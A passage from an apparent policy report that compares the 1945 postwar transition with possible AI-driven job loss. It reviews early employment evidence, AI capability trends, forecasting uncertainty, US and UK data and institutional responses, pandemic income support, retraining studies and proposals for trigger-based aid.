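To show that planning contributed more, researchers would need to compare people or firms that were alike except in the help they received. They could compare how soon similar companies rehired when their claims went to faster or slower settlement offices. They could also compare how long veterans waited before taking a job when they qualified for slightly different amounts of discharge pay. Palmer's cards name each person's employers, so in principle researchers could match the cards to the government's contract records. But the sample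 has only about 300 laid-off workers from 1945, so the cards alone would probably be too few to detect a modest effect.

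## How far a transition driven by AI would resemble 1945

Americans who want the government to prepare for job losses from AI have already taken the GI Bill as a model. In 2023 Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was preparing a bill to train workers for an economy with AI. According to Axios (2023), she compared the situation to the end of World War II, when policymakers expected a depression if Congress did not pass the GI Bill. TechTarget quoted her recalling that people had asked what the future economy would be: "And we gave them the GI Bill, and they created it."

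Robusto (2025), in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and credits the GI Bill with "nearly entirely avoiding increased unemployment after the war". This overstates the bill's effect, because unemployment peaked several months before veterans' enrollment surged. Cantwell also overstates its effect on education, which was moderate. The GI Bill is a better example of planning early, because Congress passed it fourteen months before Japan surrendered.

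*Lessons From 1955* (Frazier, 2025) recommends a different precedent, the congressional hearings on automation that Representative Wright Patman held that year. Patman's committee wanted the economy to grow so that displaced workers could find other jobs, labor market data to improve, and companies to pay for part of the harm that automation did to workers. The 1955 case is closer to AI in one way, since private employers were buying machines at their own pace, but it differs from 1945 in that no army was about to return to civilian work.

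Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) examines Trade Adjustment Assistance, which the United States set up more than 60 years ago because lawmakers expected imports to put people out of work. The program failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, which is evidence against treating the GI Bill as proof that early preparation works.

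### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and measured employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

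| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

The last two rows give the study's main result. Employment of young people in exposed occupations was at 0.89 of its starting level, while employment of their less exposed peers was at 1.10. Since 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, employment in the exposed group was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. The same calculation a year earlier gave 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

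Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they use it mainly as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. Some of the occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap shrinks when they control for education. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which has too many large firms. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Older workers in these occupations were not hurt, as they would have been in a general slump.

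Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey and found no significant rise that June, July or August, whether they compared recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. They also calculated a broader rate that included people who said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it had not risen significantly either.

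Both findings can be right. A graduate who can't get a job at a software company may work in a shop or go back to school, and neither counts as unemployment. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll sample, so it could miss a modest rise. The 1946 unemployment rate likewise missed people who were not looking for work.

The effect on pay is less clear. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked the AI model Claude to do. It found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations after 2023, mostly among low earners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that employers adjusted the number of workers and not base pay. Low wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic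 and their growth was due to slow, which may explain part of the Apollo result.

Workers report little displacement. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 percent said AI had helped them get promoted, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of that sample is fewer than 40 people, and the survey could not count jobs that employers never advertised.

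The change so far is much slower than in 1945, when the armed forces shrank by more than nine million people in a year. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, which uses ADP data, reports that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI still grew by 0.1 percent in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed.

### How fast AI is improving

Employment data reflect what companies did with earlier models, and the models are changing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.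 They also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, models' time horizons would reach a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, in under ten months, and a year in a little less than two years. These dates are only extrapolations, but they don't depend much on the exact starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in timing the human testers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error of that size would shift the dates by about four months.

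However, doubling a task's length does not always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026) recalculated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects our reading of the early trend more than the recent trend, because the best models' horizons are well beyond 30 minutes.

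Whether the tasks used to test AI resemble jobs matters more for employment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

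In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, with data on real use inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio were constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half at METR's rate of doubling. Naam finds that the ratio is growing, so the lag may be longer.

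AI could also speed up its own development. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on one index of capabilities had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup, though it had no decisive evidence.

### What planners had in 1945 and would lack with AI

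Planners in the 1940s did not know when the war would end, but the day would be obvious to everyone when it came, so they could tie their plans to it. An AI transition will have no comparable starting day, because capabilities and hiring both change month by month.

A government can instead choose its own signal for when to act. Fortune (2026) describes a House proposal that would tax large AI companies, raise the rate automatically if unemployment rose, and spend the revenue on creating jobs. But the fall in young people's employment has not clearly shown up in unemployment, so a government waiting for that signal would not have acted yet.

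The people who had to change jobs in 1945 were also easy to identify. Every soldier had a service record, and every war plant had a contract with the government or with a government contractor. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether officials can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers who will lose their jobs. A company may cut staff because of weak sales and cite AI to please investors, or cut staff because of AI and cite weak sales. Young people who were never hired are even harder to identify, because no employer has a record of them losing a job.

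In 1945, officials misjudged how many people leaving war work would look for another job, so the number who would need one was less certain than the records suggest.

Many soldiers had a civilian job to return to, whereas someone whose occupation AI takes over would not. But most laid-off American war workers also had to find work in a different industry. They could do this without much retraining because shops and offices needed staff and were willing to hire people who had built aircraft.

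Robusto argues that AI may close off this route. Earlier machines did a fixed set of tasks, and the new work they created, such as running railroads, stayed with people for decades. AI models can learn new tasks, including tasks that exist only because of AI. Economists call the creation of new work for people the *reinstatement effect*, and Robusto expects it to weaken if AI can take over the new work too. This may be right for work at a computer, but it is less certain for work that needs a body, a license or a customer's trust. Robusto concedes that forecasters cannot easily tell which skills will remain safe.

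The largest difference is in demand, because AI does not build up a backlog of postponed purchases as the war did. AI may still create demand by making goods cheaper and leaving people with more to spend, but that spending creates jobs only if people, rather than AI, do the extra work. Plenty of useful work remains undone, such as building homes and caring for old people, but the families who need it today may lack the incomes and savings that buyers had in 1946.

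The fall in output per hour also helped keep unemployment low in 1945, even though the country was producing much less. AI is expected to raise output per hour. If output per hour rises by 10 percent while the country's total output grows by 4 percent, total hours of work fall by more than 5 percent (1.04 ÷ 1.10 = 0.945). Unemployment could then be high even though the country is richer.

In 1945 the federal government employed the soldiers and was the war plants' main customer, so it could decide how fast to release people and how quickly to pay. With AI, thousands of private employers make these decisions, and they owe nothing to applicants they turn down. Frazier points out that technology companies have minimal obligations to workers their products displace, and that federal agencies have been slow even to study the effect on their own staff. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak,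 2026) describes RAISE US, a new nonprofit for retraining workers that deals mainly with states and large employers, not with Washington.

Governments also had wartime powers over prices, materials and workers, which a peacetime government starts without. This matters less than the missing backlog. Price control and rationing dealt with a shortage of goods, which AI does not threaten to cause. The GI Bill and the Contract Settlement Act, which supported people between jobs and companies between contracts, were ordinary laws, though the war gave Congress a reason to pass them early. Patman's committee still expected Congress to plan three to five years ahead, and Frazier thinks that habit has weakened.

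### Three ways the change could go

People who study how AI affects work disagree about whether displaced workers will find other jobs, and how soon. According to Robusto, most economists expect manageable changes similar to those of the past. Democracy Journal reports that Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs and the consulting firm McKinsey expect AI to add more jobs than it removes, as earlier technologies did. Employment figures through mid-2026 fit this view best, though most of them reflect the use of weaker models than those now on sale.

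If the change is gradual, many of the measures used in 1945 would be of little use. For example, a points system isn't needed when people leave their jobs a few at a time over twenty years. The experience with training would still apply, because a program to retrain workers displaced by AI could easily repeat the waste in the GI Bill's trade schools, particularly if nobody knows which skills will last.

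Gradual change can also be hard on particular places. Stamato recalls in *Preparing for a New Age* that when American towns lost their factories around the turn of this century, recovery took generations and many people never saw it. Low national unemployment would not have helped them, just as it did not help many of the women laid off from war plants in 1945.

A second view is that AI will displace many people quickly but that new work will follow. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for example, thinks AI may at first replace most programmers and still create more jobs than it destroys. More of the 1945 record applies here than in either of the other cases, since the task would again be to support people through a gap:

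- Income support has to exist beforehand and cover everyone who loses work. The GI Bill met the first condition but not the second, because it left out civilian war workers.
- Officials can pay first and settle the details later, as they did with canceled war contracts. A benefit for people displaced by AI could work the same way, with an interim payment before anyone decides what caused the layoff. Some people would get money they were not entitled to, and Congress accepted that cost in 1944.
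- Shorter hours spread the available work, but they also cut weekly pay, which was the main grievance behind the strikes of 1946.

The main uncertainty is how long the gap between jobs would last. A year of allowances was enough for most veterans because employers were hiring. Nobody can say whether a year would be enough if AI spread rapidly.

The third position is that demand for human labor will fall and stay low. Democracy Journal quotes Bill Gates's projection that in ten years people will not be needed "for most things". This deserves to be taken seriously because AI may differ from earlier machines in the way Robusto describes, which would make the history of those machines a poor guide. There are three objections: people have often predicted the end of work, current models still fail at much of what an employee does, and people may prefer to buy some services from other people. Rapid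 progress in AI has weakened the objection about current models more than the other two.

The American measures would be of little use in this scenario. A year of allowances only delays the problem, and schooling is a poor investment if AI can do the new job before the student has learned it. Robusto similarly criticizes unemployment insurance for treating job loss as temporary. Japan's relief works are more relevant because many workers stayed in them into old age, although officials had designed them as a bridge to regular jobs.

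If AI caused a lasting loss of work, governments could still use offices that can find people and pay them reliably. Deciding who is entitled to what would be harder. In 1944 Congress could justify generous benefits by pointing to veterans' military service. People whose work AI replaces would need a different claim, perhaps as citizens of a country that had grown richer while they lost their wages.

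### Forecasting AI's effect on jobs

Current forecasts of AI and employment differ far more than those of 1945. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (recounted in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, an earlier version of the payroll study). The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. McKinsey's 2023 forecast, which Robusto reviews, was that automation would take over tasks that fill about 30 percent of working hours by 2030 and that new work would likely offset the losses.

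Both of Hagen's 1945 projections showed a slump, whereas today's forecasts, taken together, point in both directions. But most people see one forecast at a time, and each usually describes a single path. Someone who had read only the Senate staff's figure would prepare for something quite different from someone who had read only McKinsey's.

Jobs destroyed are also easily confused with people unemployed. The Senate staff's figure of 100 million jobs destroyed corresponds to the roughly 25 million Americans in military-related employment during the war, not to the 2.7 million who were unemployed in early 1946. To predict unemployment from the number of jobs destroyed, a forecaster also has to estimate how many new jobs will appear, how many people will leave the labor force and how far hours will fall.

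Net job loss, like unemployment in Hagen's method, is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. Subtracting an illustrative 27 percent of hours replaced by new work from McKinsey's 30 percent gives a net loss of 3 percent. If each estimate is wrong by up to a tenth of its value, the result could be anything from a loss of 8.7 percent to a gain of 2.7 percent, so a forecaster would not know whether to expect a shortage of work or of workers.

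The forecasters of 1945 also went wrong by assuming that wartime spending habits would last, and exposure scores involve a similar assumption, that AI's abilities will stay the same. The main scores in the payroll study rate tasks by whether GPT-4 (2023) or tools built on it could help with them. They are useful for comparing occupations over the past three years, but an occupation with a low score may not stay safe as models improve. Frazier adds that rating tasks one by one misses new companies that organize the work differently and never create the job.

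Preparation need not wait for a better forecast. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job loss is "no excuse" for failing to help workers now. The National Resources Planning Board told Congress almost exactly the same thing in 1943.

Better data could at least show earlier which kind of change is under way. If AI displaces people only temporarily, those who lose jobs exposed to AI, or fail to get them, should find other work within a year or so, as most laid-off war workers did. If the loss is lasting, more of them should remain out of work, and the gap should spread from young people to experienced ones. Data from a fixed panel of firms don't cover people who leave for an employer outside it. Governments could instead use tax and benefit records to compile work histories like those Gladys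 Palmer collected, without waiting six years to survey workers.

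## What governments have in place for job loss from AI

The American and British governments have so far done more to measure AI's effect on work than to help the people it displaces. By early December 2026, the US government had promised a research hub, and Congress was debating bills on data and training. Britain had a monitoring unit, a research institute and two new ministerial posts. Neither country had created a benefit for people who lose work to AI, so those people would depend on general unemployment support, which came under severe strain during the pandemic in 2020.

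### Counting the jobs

Ordinary labor statistics have weakened just when officials want more from them. The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly household survey whose response rate fell from about 90 percent in 2013 to below 70 percent in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the results, lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025. A government shutdown that autumn left the country without an unemployment rate for October, the first gap since 1948. In September 2026 the Bureau was moving its state figures on job openings and turnover from monthly to annual release, according to Newsroom America.

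The problem was worse in Britain, where only about 17 percent of households answered the Labour Force Survey in the third quarter of 2023 and the statistics office suspended the main estimates for several months. Low response reduces accuracy most for small groups, such as people in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The federal government's main response to job loss from AI is the AI Workforce Research Hub, a planned portal of government and private data. According to GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, the administration's AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department to set up the hub and lead a "sustained Federal effort" on AI and work. In April 2026 a department official promised to open it in "the coming months" (FedScoop, *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*, 2026). In July the department still described the hub as forthcoming,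 and it had not launched by early December. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data, including LinkedIn, Walmart, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Data from such companies can show changes in hiring sooner than surveys can. But the companies choose what to share, and several sell the AI that the hub will study.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would write the hub into law. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in December 2025, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it in July 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys and track how workers move between affected jobs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, it would also let the department hire up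 to 20 AI experts outside the usual civil service rules and give state and local workforce agencies $3 million in support over five fiscal years. That averages about $60,000 per state for the whole period, which would not pay for one analyst for a year in most states.

The PREPARE Act would also add information about AI to the layoff notices that some employers must already give. Under the WARN Act, a 1988 law, employers with 100 or more workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. The bill would require these notices to state when AI was a substantial factor, estimate the percentage of jobs lost to it and describe any retraining. A discussion draft released in June 2026 by two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has a similar disclosure rule. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition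 to the draft as a whole from industry, civil society and labor groups.

New York State has already tried asking employers whether automation contributed to layoffs. In March 2025 it added a checkbox for this to its layoff notice, and in the first months no employer ticked it. Either AI had caused few mass layoffs in the state or companies saw no advantage in admitting it, and officials can't tell which from the form. Layoff notices also don't cover the young people whom employers never hired. Another bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require large companies to report positions they left unfilled because of AI, though it would still rely on each company's judgment of its own reasons.

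Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested a better method at the July hearing. Employers already report wages to the states for unemployment insurance. If they also reported each worker's occupation, and statisticians linked these records to surveys of which firms use AI, researchers could compare hiring at firms that do and do not use it, without asking companies about their motives. The comparison would not prove that AI caused any difference in hiring, because firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, but it would cover people who change employers.

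Singapore has a simpler reporting duty. Since November 2021, employers with at least ten employees have had to notify the government of each redundancy within five working days of telling the worker. This gives officials a fast count of redundancies but doesn't establish what caused them. Britain has relied on businesses to volunteer information about AI itself. In June 2026 the government asked them to share data on how AI was changing their roles, skills and staffing, according to *AI and the workforce* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS.

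### Looking ahead and settling disputes

Britain has done more than the United States to set up official ways of anticipating AI's effects on jobs. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the AI and the Future of Work Unit in her department. Its job is to monitor AI's effects on the economy and the labor market and advise ministers on when new policies are needed (Markson 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). Governments need such advice when a change is gradual and no single date, like V-J Day, tells them when to act. Kendall also wanted the unit to bring together the work, education and business departments and the Treasury. But those departments, not the unit, control benefits, training budgets and job centers.

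The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledged that there was not yet enough evidence to answer many of the most important policy questions. In the House of Lords, a minister said the government was planning "for all possible outcomes". According to Westminster Brief, another peer replied that the government did not appear to have tested a scenario in which AI displaced people much faster than new jobs appeared. Diana Johnson, the employment minister, said in a written answer that the Department for Work and Pensions had made no current assessment of AI's potential effect on employment, but that the government was planning for a range of plausible outcomes.

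PoliticsHome suspected that officials were doing more modelling than they admitted, and were hiding it to avoid alarming voters. Colleges and employers cannot prepare for a plan they have not seen, as American manufacturers found in 1943.

Responsibility moved closer to the prime minister in July 2026. The UK government appointed a minister for AI who attends Cabinet and a minister for the future of work, according to *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) by IFOW, a research institute that had campaigned for such posts. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a taskforce at the center of government under Lord Vallance. UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), a ministerial answer of November 30, reports that the autumn Budget gave another £23 million to an AI Economics Institute, which will study how AI affects productivity,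 employment and living standards across regions and generations.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee in early December that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. Kendall, by then out of the Cabinet, wrote that the country was not prepared for AI's wider social and economic effects. *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026) cites as an example Alan Milburn's recent report on youth unemployment, which acknowledges that AI could have a large effect but bases its proposals on the assumption that plenty of jobs will be available.

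The wartime Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion could settle disputes between agencies. Britain's new arrangements come closer to this than anything in Washington, because a minister who attends Cabinet can take a dispute between the Treasury and the work department to the prime minister. However, a unit, a taskforce, an institute and two ministers now work on related questions, and the government has not announced that any of them can overrule a department.

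The American hub would be a research project within one department. If the Labor Department wanted longer unemployment benefits and the Treasury objected to the cost, the White House would have to settle the dispute without an office set up to do so. Congress has also concentrated on data and training. GovAI counted six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that dealt explicitly with AI's effects on the labor market, and found that these were their two main priorities.

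Private groups are doing some of the wider planning. Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican former speaker of the House, lead the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce. It is writing policy "playbooks" for several possible futures in time to influence the next presidential platforms. Unlike the employers in the wartime Committee for Economic Development, the commission will need a government to adopt most of what it recommends.

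### The pandemic as a test of income support

In the spring of 2020, American unemployment insurance faced the kind of rush of claims that Washington had expected in 1946. More than 6 million people filed a first claim in a single week, up from a little over 200,000 a week before the pandemic. The states still ran the system, as they had when Congress refused to expand it during the war. In 2019, fewer than three in ten unemployed people drew regular benefits. Most states paid benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida and North Carolina paid them for only 12, and the self-employed were generally not covered.

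On March 27, 2020, Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit and created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for the self-employed and others whom state systems did not cover. Lawmakers chose a flat sum because many states' computers could not be quickly reprogrammed to pay a set share of each person's old wage. A worker who had earned $500 a week and qualified for $250 from the state therefore received $850. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra, in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020), calculated that 76 percent of eligible workers could get more from benefits than they had earned.

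The program for the self-employed was slower to pay because states had to build it from nothing, and some took about two months to start paying. It was also easier to cheat, because claimants at first certified their own eligibility and officials often had no employer's record to check. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11 to 15 percent of the total.

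Paying first and checking later worked much better for canceled war contracts than for state payments in 2020, because the Army already knew each company and could inspect its factory and accounts. Many states in 2020 were paying people they did not know over the internet. An interim payment for people displaced by AI would need reliable records of identity and earnings from the start, or it could lose money on the same scale.

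On March 20, 2020, Britain promised to pay 80 percent of the wages of employees whose employers kept them on without work, up to £2,500 a month. It could open the scheme to claims one month later because employers already reported their payrolls to the tax authority every payday. The scheme supported 11.7 million jobs, and the tax authority estimated that error and fraud took about 5 percent of the money. But furlough is useful only for jobs that will come back. Most people who lost their jobs to AI for good would instead claim Universal Credit, which depends on household income and savings and normally takes five weeks to make its first payment.

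AI's clearest effect so far has been on the hiring of young people. American unemployment insurance does little for them because claimants need a recent record of earnings, which a graduate who cannot find a first job does not have. In April 2025 Singapore, which had long avoided unemployment benefits, introduced payments of up to S$6,000 over six months for lower- and middle-income workers who had lost a job involuntarily. It also excludes people who have never been hired. The wartime GI Bill avoided this problem for veterans by counting months of service instead of civilian earnings.

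### What retraining has achieved

Between 2011 and 2013, researchers for the US Labor Department randomly assigned more than 30,000 job seekers in 28 areas to three levels of help. One group could use only basic services such as job listings, a second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and a third could get all of that plus money for training. After 30 months, access to staff had raised people's earnings, but access to training money had not measurably raised them further. Many people in the other groups had found training elsewhere, so the experiment is a weak test of training itself and a fairer test of what government training grants add.

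Studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for workers who lost their jobs to imports, have reached conflicting results. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that, four years later, participants earned about $3,300 a year less. But the participants may have had worse prospects from the start in ways the data didn't capture. The economist Benjamin Hyman avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) by relying on differences between the officials who decided whether a group of workers qualified. Some were more lenient than others, and chance largely determined who handled each case. Workers whose groups were approved gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned close to $50,000 more than workers whose groups were denied.

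Hyman's method is stronger. The result suggests that training can pay off for displaced workers, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years. If AI makes skills obsolete sooner, workers will have less time to earn back the same training cost.

The training programs with the best results prepare people for particular jobs with employers who are hiring. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of such programs in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. These programs screened applicants first and mostly served low-wage workers, so a laid-off accountant might not gain as much. The programs also depend on someone knowing which employers will still be hiring when the course ends.

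Current plans are larger and less specific. The British government offers free AI training to every adult and wants to equip 10 million workers with AI skills by 2030. That target measures how many people are trained, but not whether they find or keep a job. A smaller pilot looks more promising. From early 2027, it will give unemployed young people in northeast England at least six months of paid work experience with AI training through companies such as Accenture and Microsoft, according to The London Weekly. If the pilot has more applicants than places, officials could choose participants by lottery and compare them with the applicants who weren't chosen to learn whether it works.

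In the United States, the nonprofit RAISE US has more than $500 million for new forms of education and training, as Boak reported in June 2026. Federal officials can also send money to places where a large employer closes. In July the Department of Labor awarded $5.6 million to help people in Florida communities affected by the closure of Spirit Airlines. When the hiring of graduates falls gradually, applicants have no comparable event to cite in a grant application.

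### Proposals to prepare in advance

The most detailed recent American plan came out in early December 2026 from a task force of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. The task force made 19 recommendations for government, companies and others to design or put in place within 12 to 24 months (EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026)). They include a data partnership run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, paid residencies for people starting their careers, changes to unemployment insurance, help with moving house, and adjustment assistance for workers displaced by AI. An "AI Prosperity Fund" would pay for some of this, but the task force did not say how large the fund should be or settle where the money should come from.

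AI companies have also made proposals. Google has endorsed several bipartisan workforce bills in Congress and in June 2026 added eight more proposals on training and worker support. Workforce bills like these would require little of the companies that sell AI. Anthropic went further in *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (2025), a list of ideas that the company said it did not necessarily endorse. The paper matched policies to the severity of the change, with training grants for almost any scenario, adjustment assistance and possibly taxes on AI use if displacement grew, and national investment funds if the change was very fast.

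British unions want more than training. The Trades Union Congress called a £20 million package for young job seekers "tentative first steps" and asked for a "digital dividend" for workers, according to Morning Star's *Labour's AI support package lacks 'concrete action,' unions say*. In the TUC's *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the unions accept that AI may create new kinds of jobs, but they are concerned about when those jobs will come, how good they will be and who will get them.

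Governments can avoid a delay by writing the response into law and letting an economic indicator start it. American law has done this in a limited way since 1970, with states paying extra weeks of unemployment benefits when the unemployment rate among insured workers crosses a set level. Under the basic version, a state adds up to 13 weeks when that rate averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 20 percent above its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months.

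Sahm's rule also shows that a trigger can go off without a recession. In July 2024 the three-month average unemployment rate was 4.13 percent, 0.53 points above its low of 3.6, but no recession followed. A government that had adopted the proposal would have sent out payments in a growing economy. The cost of a false alarm depends on what the trigger starts. Payments to every household cost the full amount whether or not a slump comes. Longer unemployment benefits cost little if people are finding jobs, because few stay unemployed long enough to collect them. At an illustrative $400 a week, 13 extra weeks would cost $520 million for 100,000 people and $10.4 billion for 2 million.

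Missing a real change may be the larger danger with AI. A trigger based on national unemployment would not have started aid yet. One based on payroll data, set to act when young people in exposed occupations fell 15 percent behind their peers, would have started payments in mid-2025, before researchers could say how much of the gap was due to AI. Choosing an indicator therefore requires predicting how AI will affect employment. If Congress ties aid to layoffs but AI mainly reduces hiring, the law will reach few of the people affected, even if it works as written.

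Special assistance for workers displaced by AI has a similar weakness. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, investigators had to decide whether imports had contributed to each group's job losses, and an AI version would require them to decide the same about AI. The PREPARE Act would only have officials study and design such a program, which leaves room to change it but would not help anyone who lost a job in the meantime. Better general unemployment insurance would not require anyone to decide whether AI contributed to a job loss. It would also help people who lose work for other reasons, which raises the cost but means the money would not be wasted if AI's effects turned out to be small.

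*No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) reports a related case by Rachel Lipson for help that would be worth having even if the shock from AI is limited. Lipson focuses on people early in their careers, but the reasoning also applies to government systems. Secure identity checks, wage records that include occupations, and state computers that can pay a percentage of past wages would be useful in an ordinary recession. Congress could pay for all of these now and decide later how generous the benefits should be and how long they should last.
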